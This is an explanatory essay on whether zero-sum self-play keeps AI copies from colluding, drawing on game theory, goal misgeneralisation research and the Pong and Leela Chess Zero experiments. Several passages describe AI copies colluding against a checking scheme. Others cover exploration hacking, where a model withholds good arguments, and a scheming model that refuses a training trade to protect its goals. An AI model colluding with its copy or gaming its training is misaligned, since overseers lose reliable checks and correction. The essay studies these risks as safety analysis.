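# Does zero-sum self-play make an AI indifferent to its own copy?

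## Self-play, constant-sum reward and what indifference would mean

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play a game against a copy of itself. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later used the method to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The games are usually zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses.

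Strictly opposed rewards interest AI safety researchers because some of their proposals use one copy of a system to check another's work, and the check fails if the copies help each other. Whether opposed rewards prevent this depends on what a network learns to pursue during self-play, which may differ from the reward its trainers give it.

### Learning a game against a copy

A trained network that plays a game is a *policy*, a rule that takes an observation, such as the current tic-tac-toe board, and returns a probability for each possible move. One game from the first move to the final score is an *episode*, and the side a player takes is its *seat*. In tic-tac-toe, the player in one seat always moves first. When the game ends, a scoring program gives each seat a *reward*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Players receive no reward before then. A training algorithm then adjusts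 the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that moves from well-scored games become more probable and moves from badly scored games less so. This general method is called *reinforcement learning*.

In self-play, the same network plays both sides of a game. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. An instruction at the start of the text tells the model which side it is playing. The model writes some reasoning and a move, the game program updates the game, and the same weights then produce the other side's reply. One practical advantage is that the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the games never become too easy, and nobody has to write training problems by hand.

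Self-play also has a looser meaning. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as running a learning algorithm against copies of itself, which allows two networks to start alike and then diverge. In OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, simulated robots learned sumo wrestling and football-like games. Each robot had a separately trained network, and the robots also faced opponents saved from earlier in training. Indifference to a copy is a sharper question when the weights are shared, because the opponent is then another running instance of the same network.

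### Rewards that add up to a constant

A reward scheme is *constant-sum* if the two players' rewards add up to the same number in every possible outcome:

r₁ + r₂ = c.

Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, so c is 0. In chess tournaments c is 1, because a win earns 1 point and a draw earns each player half a point. Subtracting half a point from each player after every game would make chess scoring zero-sum too, without changing how either player should play. Constant-sum scoring matters for safety because no outcome is better for both players than another. If one player would get d more points from a different outcome, the other would get d fewer.

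Other games allow both players to gain. In the Stag Hunt, an old example from game theory that DiGiovanni and Zell use, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both do best if both hunt the stag. This is a *general-sum game*, in which some outcomes are better for both players than others. It has two *equilibria*, pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own: both hunt the stag, or both settle for rabbits. Even a selfish hunter has a reason to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate.

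A small change to the scoring can turn a constant-sum game into a general-sum one. Suppose the tic-tac-toe program gave both players −1 for a draw. The rewards would then add up to −2 after a draw and 0 after any other result. Two copies that tossed a coin to decide who should win would each expect 0 instead of the −1 they would get from a draw, so they would have a motive to fix their games.

Extra rewards that trainers add to speed up learning can have the same effect. OpenAI's robots at first earned points for actions such as standing and moving forward, which both robots could earn at once. The researchers gradually reduced those points to zero, leaving only the rewards for winning and losing. Until then, the robots' rewards were not strictly opposed, although the contest itself was.

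A designer can test whether the rewards in a game cancel out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model write new games for self-play but kept the code that assigns rewards out of its reach. They then replayed each game to confirm, among other things, that the rewards cancelled out. Such a test checks the scoring program, but not what the trained network has come to pursue, which is not written down anywhere in a comparable form.

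### Training one seat at a time

If one network plays both sides of a zero-sum game, it is not obvious what it should maximise. Its average score over the two seats is always 0, whether it plays brilliantly or at random, so that average offers nothing to improve. Li and colleagues therefore define the objective for each seat separately:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)].

Here θ stands for the weights, τ for one seat's observations and moves in one game, and R(τ) for that seat's final reward. E is the average over many games against a copy of the current policy. When the algorithm computes the update for one seat, it treats the copy's moves as a fixed part of the environment. It then does the same for the other seat and adds the two updates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, describes this as turning a two-player game into a single-agent problem.

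The size of each adjustment depends on how a result compares with what that seat usually earns. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average for each seat and subtract it from the reward. If the first mover has averaged +0.4, the second mover must have averaged −0.4. A draw then counts as −0.4 for the first mover and +0.4 for the second, so the adjusted rewards still sum to zero.

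Under this arrangement, neither copy earns anything for its opponent's success. If the copy moving second deliberately leaves a line open and the first mover completes it, the second mover scores −1, and the algorithm makes the move that left the line open less probable in that position. The first mover's +1 does not reduce this penalty, because the algorithm credits it only to the first mover's own moves. According to the overview, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see the whole board, but it may cycle in games with hidden information or joint gains.

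### Episodic myopia

Each game of tic-tac-toe starts from an empty board, and the algorithm credits a move only with the result of the game in which it occurred. Many safety researchers would like the trained network to have *episodic myopia*, which means caring only about what happens within the current episode. A myopic player would not deliberately lose one game in the hope of a favour in a later one.

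Myopia is desirable mainly because a network with longer-term concerns could try to influence its own training. It might play in whatever way preserves its current goals through the next update. One version of this is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids well-rewarded behaviour so that training does not reinforce it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that withholds good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them.

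A long horizon alone does not give two opposed players a common interest, because the total reward over a thousand constant-sum games is still constant. But copies share one set of weights, and every update changes both alike. If the network cared what its weights became, it would have that interest in common with its opponent, whatever the score of the game. A myopic network would not have this common interest. However, rewarding a network one episode at a time does not guarantee myopia, since a network with longer-range goals can earn the same rewards as long as it plays each game well.

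### The safeguard claim

When one AI checks another, the two might collude. Copies are the obvious concern because they reason alike, can predict each other, and may well want the same things. The argument for constant-sum reward as a safeguard is that it removes the motive. If two copies can gain nothing jointly, neither has a reason to help the other. Any favour lowers the giver's reward by exactly as much as it raises the receiver's, and a promise to return the favour later doesn't change this, because the total is fixed. Training pushes in the same direction, as with the open line in tic-tac-toe.

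Two people whose interests are strictly opposed can still both welcome a bet if they disagree about the odds. Copies with the same information should judge the odds alike, so they should not both welcome the bet. They are also equally capable, so neither can overwhelm the other. AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who picks the winner, relies on opposed rewards to make each debater expose the other's errors.

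This reasoning is hard to fault for players who want only their reward. Its weak point is the assumption that a network trained on a constant-sum reward is such a player.

### Three senses of indifference

Calling a network indifferent to its copy could mean that it shows the copy no favour in the games it trained on and that it takes a winning line as readily against itself as against any other opponent. An observer can check for this indifference in trained play by reading the games. The reward bears directly only on this sense of indifference, because the scoring program scores only those games.

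A broader sense of indifference concerns behaviour in new situations. The same network might meet its copy in a Stag Hunt, divide a sum of money with it, or have the chance to report its mistakes. The tic-tac-toe reward covers none of these, so how the network acts depends on how its training generalises. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about debate, that models which have reached equilibrium in training may stop playing their best strategies once conditions change. Cooperation in a new situation would not prove care, since a selfish hunter also cooperates if it expects a share of the stag.

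Indifference in the learned goal would mean that the copy's payoff has no weight of its own, positive or negative, in what the network actually pursues. An agent that wants the copy to lose is spiteful rather than indifferent, although both attitudes lead to the same moves in a zero-sum game.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) calls a network's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally or to desire anything, and the paper notes that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour.

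Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more formal test. They compare two explanations of a policy's recorded behaviour, one on which it comes from an agent maximising some reward function and one on which it comes from a device following a fixed rule. If the agent explanation makes the record more probable, they ask which reward function R the agent seems to maximise:

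P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

The probability of a reward function R given the record τ is proportional to how well R predicts the record, multiplied by how plausible R was beforehand. If two reward functions predict the same moves in every recorded game, as many pairs do in constant-sum games, only their prior plausibility can distinguish them.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues, an agent is rewarded in training for reaching a coin that is always at the end of a video-game level. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent still runs to the end of the level.

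The end of the level was a *proxy* that matched the reward throughout training but not afterward. Nothing was wrong with the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that this failure can occur even when designers specify the goal perfectly. Constant sum is a property of the specification, so a designer can get it exactly right and still end up with a network that pursues something else.

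Tic-tac-toe shows how such a goal could give copies a shared interest. Against an opponent that never errs, the best possible result is a draw. Suppose a network learned only to avoid losing and didn't care whether it drew or won. Once both copies play well, it earns the same reward as a network that wants to win, so training does little to favor one over the other. But two copies that only want to avoid losing are not really opponents, since a draw satisfies both. In a new game where players may agree to a draw, they would have every reason to do so at once, even if one of them were in a winning position.

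The reward scheme does not determine which of these goals a real network acquires. For each case, the questions are whether a network trained by self-play with strictly opposed rewards still gives its copy no help when the game changes, and which goal best explains its behavior.

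## Matching pennies: many goals that earn the same reward

Even tic-tac-toe has thousands of positions, too many to check by hand how a player with a given goal would move in each. In matching pennies, each player moves only once, so a little algebra is enough to work out which goals fit the reward. Each player lays down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum.

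If both players choose heads and tails equally often, neither can gain by playing differently. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, a study of monkeys playing matching pennies, notes that this is the game's only equilibrium. Suppose instead that partway through training, the copy playing mismatcher chooses heads 60% of the time. A matcher that plays heads then wins 60% of its games and loses 40%, for an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Playing tails earns −0.2, so the training algorithm makes heads more probable for the matcher.

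### Weighing the copy's payoff

A matcher might play heads because it wants to win, but other goals lead to the same choice. One way to describe a range of them is to let the policy value its copy's reward as well as its own:

U = r_self + λ·r_copy.

Here U is what the policy maximises, and λ is the weight it puts on the copy's reward. A policy with λ = 0 is indifferent to the copy. With λ = 0.5, it gives the copy's reward half the weight of its own. With λ = −1, it is spiteful and gives the copy's losses the same weight as its own gains.

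Economists describe human altruism and spite in the same way. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) uses this expression and traces the idea to the economist Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of a "coefficient of effective sympathy". The paper's model gives every player in a group the same coefficient, which is a simplification for people but suits copies, because they share their weights.

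In a constant-sum game the copy's reward is whatever the player's own reward leaves over, r_copy = c − r_self. Putting this into the formula gives

U = r_self + λ(c − r_self) = (1 − λ)·r_self + λc.

The last term, λc, is the same whatever either player does, so it cannot affect a choice. The rest is the policy's own reward multiplied by 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, that multiplier is positive and the policy ranks its options as a purely selfish player would. If λ is 1, every option is worth the same. If λ is above 1, the ranking reverses and the policy tries to lose.

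For the matcher facing a copy that plays heads 60% of the time, the values are as follows.

| λ | Attitude to the copy | Value of heads | Value of tails | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | spite | 0.4 | −0.4 | heads |
| 0 | indifference | 0.2 | −0.2 | heads |
| 0.5 | care | 0.1 | −0.1 | heads |
| 1 | equal care for both | 0 | 0 | either |
| 1.5 | more care for the copy than for itself | −0.1 | 0.1 | tails |

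Training works against only the last two. A policy with λ = 1.5 plays tails and averages −0.2, so each update moves it away from tails. A policy with λ = 1 is indifferent between heads and tails, and training tilts it toward heads. The other three all play heads and earn the same 0.2, so the algorithm would treat them the same however many more games they played.

Training pushes against even the last two only when the copy plays one side more often than the other. If it plays heads and tails equally often, both options are worth 0 for every λ, and a policy whose goal is to lose earns as much as one whose goal is to win. Matching pennies is unusual in this way because its best strategy is random. In tic-tac-toe, a policy whose goal was to lose would keep passing up winning lines, and training would penalise it each time.

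The table assumes that a policy always takes its best option, but real policies choose with some randomness. A popular model, which Langosco and colleagues mention as a way to score how well a goal fits recorded behaviour, makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With the values above, the spiteful policy would play heads about 69% of the time, the indifferent one 60% and the caring one 55%. The spiteful policy would then earn slightly more reward. But an indifferent policy that chose less randomly, as if all its values were doubled, would also play heads 69% of the time. Within this game λ only sets a scale, so an observer could not tell a change in λ from a change in how randomly the policy chooses.

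Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Amin and Singh, distinguish this harmless ambiguity of scale from a more serious one, in which two goals agree in every observed situation but recommend different behaviour elsewhere. Ambiguity about the weight on the copy can be of either kind, because changing the weight only rescales the goal while the rewards add up to a constant, but produces a different goal once the total can change.

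Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that if two players disagree about every change of strategy, so that whenever one expects to gain the other expects to lose, their game can be made zero-sum by stretching and shifting each player's payoffs. A forum post titled *zero sum is a misnomer* describes this with a plot. If each player's payoff has its own axis, all outcomes fall on a line that slopes downward. Changing λ stretches the axes, but the line still slopes downward for every λ below 1.

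So two copies that care about each other with λ = 0.5 are as strictly opposed in matching pennies as two selfish ones. A designer can't tell from fierce competition in training whether copies have a motive to collude, because both kinds would compete fiercely. The weight matters only in games where the total payoff can vary. Milchtaich shows that in some symmetric games, mildly caring players both end up with less than selfish players would, and resentful players with more, although this can happen only when the equilibrium strategies are unstable.

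### Preferences about the game itself

A learned goal can also include something other than the two rewards. Let f be a feature of the game, such as the number of moves it lasts, and let ε be a small number that sets how much the policy cares about it:

U = r_self + ε·f.

The pressure training puts on ε depends on how much reward the policy gives up for f. Suppose that in some chess position the quickest plan wins with probability 0.90 and loses otherwise, while a slower plan wins with probability 0.89 and lasts 20 moves longer. The average rewards are 0.80 and 0.78, so the slower plan earns 0.02 less. A policy that values each extra move at ε will choose the slower plan if 20ε is more than 0.02, or ε is above 0.001. With a smaller ε it picks the quicker plan, as it would if ε were zero.

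Even when the policy is penalized, the penalty is hard to detect. Each game ends in +1 or −1, so individual results are very noisy compared with a difference of 0.02. Measuring that difference from final results at two standard errors would take about 7,500 games with each plan. Training runs for strong game players include far more games than that, but few of them reach any one position, so the algorithm has to learn the difference from many similar positions at once.

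In other positions, acting on the preference doesn't lower the reward. A player with a certain win can finish now or 20 moves later, and the reward is +1 either way. The same is true of positions that are certain draws and of choices between equally good moves. In all these cases, any ε above zero decides the choice, and nothing in the score would correct it. Some training methods discount later rewards. If each move reduced the value of a win by a tenth of a percent, a win 20 moves later would be worth about 0.98, so delay would again lower the reward by about 0.02.

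The philosopher Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines how models might come to have goals beyond their training episode. As a general rule, it says, training acts directly against a stray goal only to the extent that the goal leads the model to sacrifice reward. Carlsmith calls the remaining leeway "slack". In his example, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing an appeal to the world to solve it within the next century. Training would quickly remove that habit, but a preference that affects behaviour only when no reward is at stake would survive.

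Unlike the weight on the copy, a liking for long games gives both copies a shared interest, because they play the same game. Their two goals then add up to c + 2εf, which is no longer constant. In the chess example with ε = 0.002, the player with the advantage loses 0.02 in reward by choosing the slower plan but gains 0.04 from the extra moves. Its opponent gains on both counts. Both copies therefore prefer the longer game, although their rewards still cancel exactly.

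A weight on the copy and a preference for long games can also reinforce each other, because a policy with both counts only (1 − λ) of the lost reward against the slower plan. At λ = 0.9, the ε needed to choose that plan falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Such a policy gives up small chances of winning to satisfy a slight preference for longer games, and training would select against the combination. Reward can in this way affect λ even when λ is below 1, though training could equally well reduce ε.

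### O'Neill's card game

Experimenters who tested game theory on people faced a similar ambiguity. Predictions about how people will play for money usually depend on how much they value different sums, which the experimenter doesn't know. O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, chose a game in which the prediction doesn't depend on those values.

Okano, who later ran the game in Japan, sets out the rules in *Minimax Play by Teams* (2008). Each player holds an Ace, a Deuce, a Trey and a Joker, and both play one card at the same time. Player A wins if both play the Joker, or if they play different cards and neither is the Joker. Player B wins otherwise. In equilibrium, each player uses the Joker 40% of the time and each other card 20%, and player A wins 40% of the rounds.

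Every round ends in a win or a loss, with no third result. If p is the chance of winning and u measures how much a player values each result, the expected value of a round is

u(loss) + p·[u(win) − u(loss)].

Expected utility rises with p, the probability of winning, for anyone who would rather win than lose. Rich and poor players, or cautious and reckless ones, therefore have the same best strategy.

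O'Neill's claim was about the players' utilities for money, but the same reasoning applies to their feelings about each other. In Okano's version, the winner of a round received 50 yen and the loser nothing. A player who puts weight λ on the opponent's money values a win at 50 and a loss at 50λ. Winning is better whenever λ is below 1, so a fond player and a spiteful one should both play the Joker 40% of the time. We therefore can't infer from the card game how its players regarded each other.

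The argument for a single round does not quite suffice for Okano's experiment, because subjects played 150 rounds against one opponent and their total earnings could take many values. Wooders and Shachat cover this case in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*. They show that in a series of strictly competitive games with two outcomes each, equilibrium play in every round is an equilibrium of that round alone, whatever the players' attitudes to risk. Their proof assumes, roughly, that players prefer winning more rounds to winning fewer.

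Draws remove this protection. The network that wanted only to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe was an extreme case, but a milder liking for draws is enough. If each copy values a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a draw at 0.7, both would rather agree to a draw than play an even contest worth 0.5 on average to each.

On average, O'Neill's players chose each card and won about as often as predicted, but individuals varied a lot. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined his data and found less support for the theory than he had. Players' choices depended on their own earlier choices, and in several cases on the opponent's, and experience did not bring them closer to equilibrium.

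Okano found a similar pattern among individual students and attributed part of it to limited skill. Some students playing as B kept losing with the Joker but did not change how they played, while pairs who could discuss each move did better. Departures from the best strategy are weak evidence of an unusual goal because they may be mistakes.

Players in O'Neill's card game favoured the Ace, which looks like a small ε. Okano followed another researcher's suggestion and replaced the cards with colours to avoid this. Favouring the Ace doesn't lower a player's win rate against an opponent at equilibrium, because every card wins equally often. It lowers the win rate only if the opponent notices.

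### The coin and the wall

The card game shows that different goals can lead to the same best play. In the CoinRun experiments, a network learned a goal that its designers did not intend, and agents ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned points. Each level had a new layout, so the agent had to become good at jumping and avoiding monsters, but in training the coin was always beside the wall at the far right.

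That result didn't show which proxy the agent had learned, because heading for the wall, heading for the right-hand end and moving right all led to the reward. So the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward and guided training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, while the component that chose the agent's actions simply moved it right. If one training reward can produce different goals in two parts of an agent, a single λ may not describe a whole network either.

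Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues had always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner. When they varied its position, the agent still relied on the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

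A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), tested a different remedy. Its agent, ACE, kept learning without any reward information in levels where the coin had moved. According to the study, it pursued the coin correctly.

All these remedies depend on levels in which the coin and the wall are in different places. Constant-sum self-play has no equivalent, because the copy's reward is always c minus the player's own. No position, opponent or number of extra games can distinguish wanting to win from caring somewhat about the copy, and adding other kinds of constant-sum games does not help. GAMESMITH, which generates new games for self-play and checks that the players' rewards sum to zero, would reject the games that could distinguish these goals.

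A designer could add games with joint gains and reward each copy only for its own result. That would penalise a copy for giving up its own reward to benefit the other, but it would also give the copies something to cooperate over, which constant-sum reward was meant to avoid. Carlsmith describes the same kind of fix for models that want gold coins beyond the current episode, where training offers them more coins later in exchange for coins now and penalises them for accepting. He warns that this works less well once a model understands it is in training, because it may then decline the trade to protect its goal.

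### The case for plain winning

Many goals fit the reward, but this does not show that training finds the strange ones. Langosco and colleagues say of their own experiments that a proxy matching the reward in training is necessary for goal misgeneralisation but doesn't guarantee it. The outcome depends mostly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well.

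A network that starts from random weights and learns only by playing a board game seems most likely to learn the goal of winning. Its input is the board, and its only feedback is one number at the end of the game. To care about its copy with λ = 0.5, it would have to represent the copy's reward as valuable and weigh it against its own, yet still choose the same moves as a network that only tries to win. This extra computation earns no more reward, so a preference for simple solutions should discourage it.

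Natural selection favours helping relatives because they carry the same genes. Milchtaich describes the standard rule, in which an animal multiplies a relative's reproductive success by how closely they are related, which is 0.5 for full siblings. This might seem to suggest instead that copies, which share all their weights, would have a λ near 1.

But the training method described earlier credits each move only with the reward of the seat that made it, so the copy's gain doesn't reinforce the move that allowed it. If an algorithm credited each move with the rewards of both seats, as the analogy requires, the sum would be constant and there would be nothing to learn.

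Simplicity is a weaker argument against spite. In a two-player game without draws, "I win" and "my opponent loses" describe the same event, and neither is plainly the simpler idea. Checkmate, for instance, depends on the opponent's king, so a network could learn to attack kings without any separate notion of its own success. Its goal would then amount to wanting the opponent to lose. The network also doesn't have to learn the copy's prospects separately, because in a zero-sum game it can get them by reversing the sign of its estimate of its own chances. Indifference requires the network to treat that estimate only as a guide to its own success, which is plausible but does not follow from simplicity alone.

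The simplicity argument is even weaker against features such as game length or captured pieces. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the reward, sometimes because they provide more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, even though half were useless.

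They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care about food and love. In board games, where the reward comes only at the end, the obvious counterparts to food and love are material and territory. Both players could achieve some of these proxy goals at once.

It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had favoured neither colour nor shape. The researchers list which proxies agents tend to learn as an open question.

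Carlsmith gives arguments on both sides of a related question, whether a model's goals will extend past the episode. A goal such as solving a maths problem has no built-in time limit, and adding one may take extra work. But training doesn't directly push toward longer-term goals, and it penalises any effort the model wastes on them. This objection also applies well to a liking for long games, which sometimes means giving up a win. It applies only weakly to a moderate weight on the copy, which leads to the same choices in the training game and so wastes no effort. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that a model starts with a tangle of rules of thumb and settles on a definite goal only later, if ever. For such a network, λ would describe what it does when the game changes rather than anything it pursued during training.

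Much therefore depends on what a network is like before self-play begins. People in laboratory experiments already have attitudes to strangers, and *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) shows how a game can hide them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Proposers generally asked for only 50% to 60% of the money, and responders often rejected lopsided offers, which a purely selfish responder would not do.

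Levine explained the results by giving each player a weight on the opponent's money, positive for some and negative for others. He found that the weight also had to depend on how kind the player believed the opponent to be. In a market experiment, by contrast, the subjects behaved just as selfish players would have. They had few ways to transfer money to or from anyone else, and Levine showed that the market had equilibria in which the weights made no difference. The market data alone would have given an economist no reason to doubt that the subjects were selfish.

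A language model is more like Levine's subjects than like a network that learns a board game from scratch. Before any self-play, it has learned from human writing, much of it about people who help, envy or betray each other, so it may already have something like a weight on others' payoffs. A constant-sum reward would work against a weight of 1 or more. It puts no direct pressure on a weight below 1, so any change that self-play caused there would be a side effect.

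## Pong and Leela Chess Zero: do self-play agents come to prefer long games?

A network trained from random weights starts with no preferences, so any goal it has besides winning must come from training. One possibility is a preference for long games, which two copies could share. Two systems offer evidence on whether self-play produces this preference. One is a pair of networks that learned the video game Pong under several scoring schemes, and the other is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that became known for dragging out games it had already won.

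### Pong under nine scoring schemes

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks against each other with only the screen image as input. Each was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The networks could move up, move down, stand still or "fire", which serves the ball after a point.

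The researchers fixed the reward for conceding a point at −1 and varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from 1 down to −1. With ρ = 1 the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong. With ρ = −1 both players get −1 whenever either misses the ball, so the best they can do is keep it in play. For every ρ below 1 the two rewards add up to less than zero, so equally good players each lose (1 − ρ)/2 per point on average, and both would be better off if the rally never ended. The reward for scoring is still higher than the reward for conceding by 1 + ρ, a gap that shrinks to zero at ρ = −1.

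Under each scheme, the networks trained for 50 rounds of 250,000 steps and then played ten test games. Hits per point measure the length of a rally. Wall bounces per hit measure how often the players bounced the ball off the top or bottom of the screen, which makes it harder to return. Serving time is how long the player who had just scored took to put the ball back into play.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Advantage of scoring over conceding | Average cost of a point to each player | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time (frames) |
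|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

Only the first row is constant-sum, and in that setting the networks showed no sign of prolonging play. They kept hitting the ball at sharp angles and served quickly. Their rallies grew longer during training because both networks became better at reaching the ball, so rally length alone is weak evidence of what a player is trying to do.

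With ρ = −1, the networks learned to keep the ball in play by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball straight across. A small share of each network's actions were random, but a paddle at the edge can drift in only one direction, so its position was easy to correct. Some of these rallies went on indefinitely and others ended early, so the average of 655 hits has a very wide spread.

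Rally length changed abruptly between the two extremes. At ρ = 0, each player already lost an average of half a unit per point, yet rallies were the shortest in the experiment. They did not run into the hundreds until ρ reached −0.75, where scoring was only 0.25 better than conceding. In the journal version, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards to make the training signal equally strong in every scheme, and found the same jump. In two of their ten games at −0.75, the networks never reached the long-rally technique.

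The journal version also works out what a good player should do. When ρ is 0 or more, scoring carries no penalty and removes the risk of conceding, so each player should try to score even though both would gain from an endless rally. When ρ is between 0 and −1, an endless rally is the best result for both players, but a player who expects the rally to break down soon does better to score and take the smaller penalty. As in the Stag Hunt, each player has to trust the other to cooperate.

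Holding back a serve requires no such trust, because one player can do it alone. In the test games 1% of each network's actions were random, and one in four of those was "fire", so a network that never chose to serve would still do so about once in 400 frames. Serving times were close to that or longer at every ρ of 0 or below, which means that the networks had stopped choosing to serve. They learned to avoid starting rallies that lowered their expected reward at ρ = 0, but learned to sustain rallies together only at much lower values of ρ.

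Opponents in Pong did come to prolong play, but only under schemes that penalized both of them for finishing a point. Some trainers give language models a bonus for each turn, which creates the same common interest in playing longer. Under the zero-sum scheme, the networks played to win, and they also did well against other opponents. One of them played a network that had trained against the game's built-in opponent and won by an average of 21–2. It also beat three of four hand-coded players and lost narrowly to the quickest. If the pair had settled into a comfortable routine with each other, unfamiliar opponents would probably have beaten them easily.

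One result in the zero-sum games resembles a shared interest in playing on. Equal players should expect a future reward of about 0, but both networks' estimates were near 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate future reward. Two opponents who both expect to gain from the next point would both choose to play it, even though only one can win it.

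This could happen because the two paddles had separate networks with separate estimates. The networks were not copies, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a network treats another instance of itself. It also trained new networks for each scoring scheme and did not test whether a pair trained on zero-sum Pong would cooperate once the scoring changed.

### Leela's won endings

Leela Chess Zero reproduces the AlphaZero method for chess. Its network learns from games the program plays against itself on volunteers' computers. Both sides run the same network, so here the opponents are copies. The reward depends only on whether the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so a win in 30 moves counts the same as a win in 130. However, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

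Oliver Brausch (2020), who wrote the chess program OliThink, matched Leela against Stockfish 11, a leading conventional program, and described the games in the computer-chess forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* Leela outplayed Stockfish in the middlegame, but in won endings it gave pieces away for nothing and played well only when the fifty-move rule was about to allow a draw.

His example took 192 moves, although by his account Leela had been winning since move 40. By move 128 Stockfish had only its king left, while Leela had a knight and a pawn one square from promotion. Leela could have promoted the pawn to a queen on the next move. Instead it moved its king and knight for six moves, then promoted the pawn to a rook. Eight moves later it moved the rook, leaving the knight unprotected, and Stockfish's king captured the knight. A king and rook can force checkmate against a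 lone king in at most 16 moves. Leela took 49, one short of the 50-move limit.

Other users reported similar play. In the thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that Leela played aimlessly in simple won endings even when it could consult endgame tablebases (databases of solved positions). In another thread, *Endgame analysis*, a contributor warned that when Leela had many ways to win, it did not look for the best one and sometimes threw the win away.

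However, Leela could keep a win. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested it on every nontrivial position with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million. The paper counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, such as from a win to a draw. Without search, a strong version of the network made about 47,600 mistakes, or one in every 435 positions. With a modest search of 400 steps per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000. It made no mistakes in the ending of king and rook against king, even without search.

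Brausch's version had wandered for 49 moves in that same ending. The networks were probably different, but by this count none of those moves would have been a mistake unless it gave up the win. Haque and colleagues leave open how often the program keeps a win while moving further from checkmate, and how often it would then run into the fifty-move rule.

### How the search chooses among winning moves

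Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes how the program picks a move. For each position the network gives a probability P for every legal move and a value, which is its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program then follows lines of play forward, one after another. At each position along the way it takes the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

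Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, N is the number of times the search has taken it, N_total is the number of visits to the current position, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search toward moves that it has rarely tried and to which the network gives a high probability. If a line reaches the end of the game, the program records the result. Otherwise it uses the network's value for the last position. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

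When several moves win and Q is close to 1 for each, the search sends each new visit to the move with the largest second term. This evens out P/(1 + N) across the moves, so each move's share of the visits is roughly proportional to P. The program therefore plays the move with the highest P, whether it leads to checkmate in 10 moves or 40. Training doesn't correct this, because P is trained to match the search's visits, and the search doesn't favor quicker wins.

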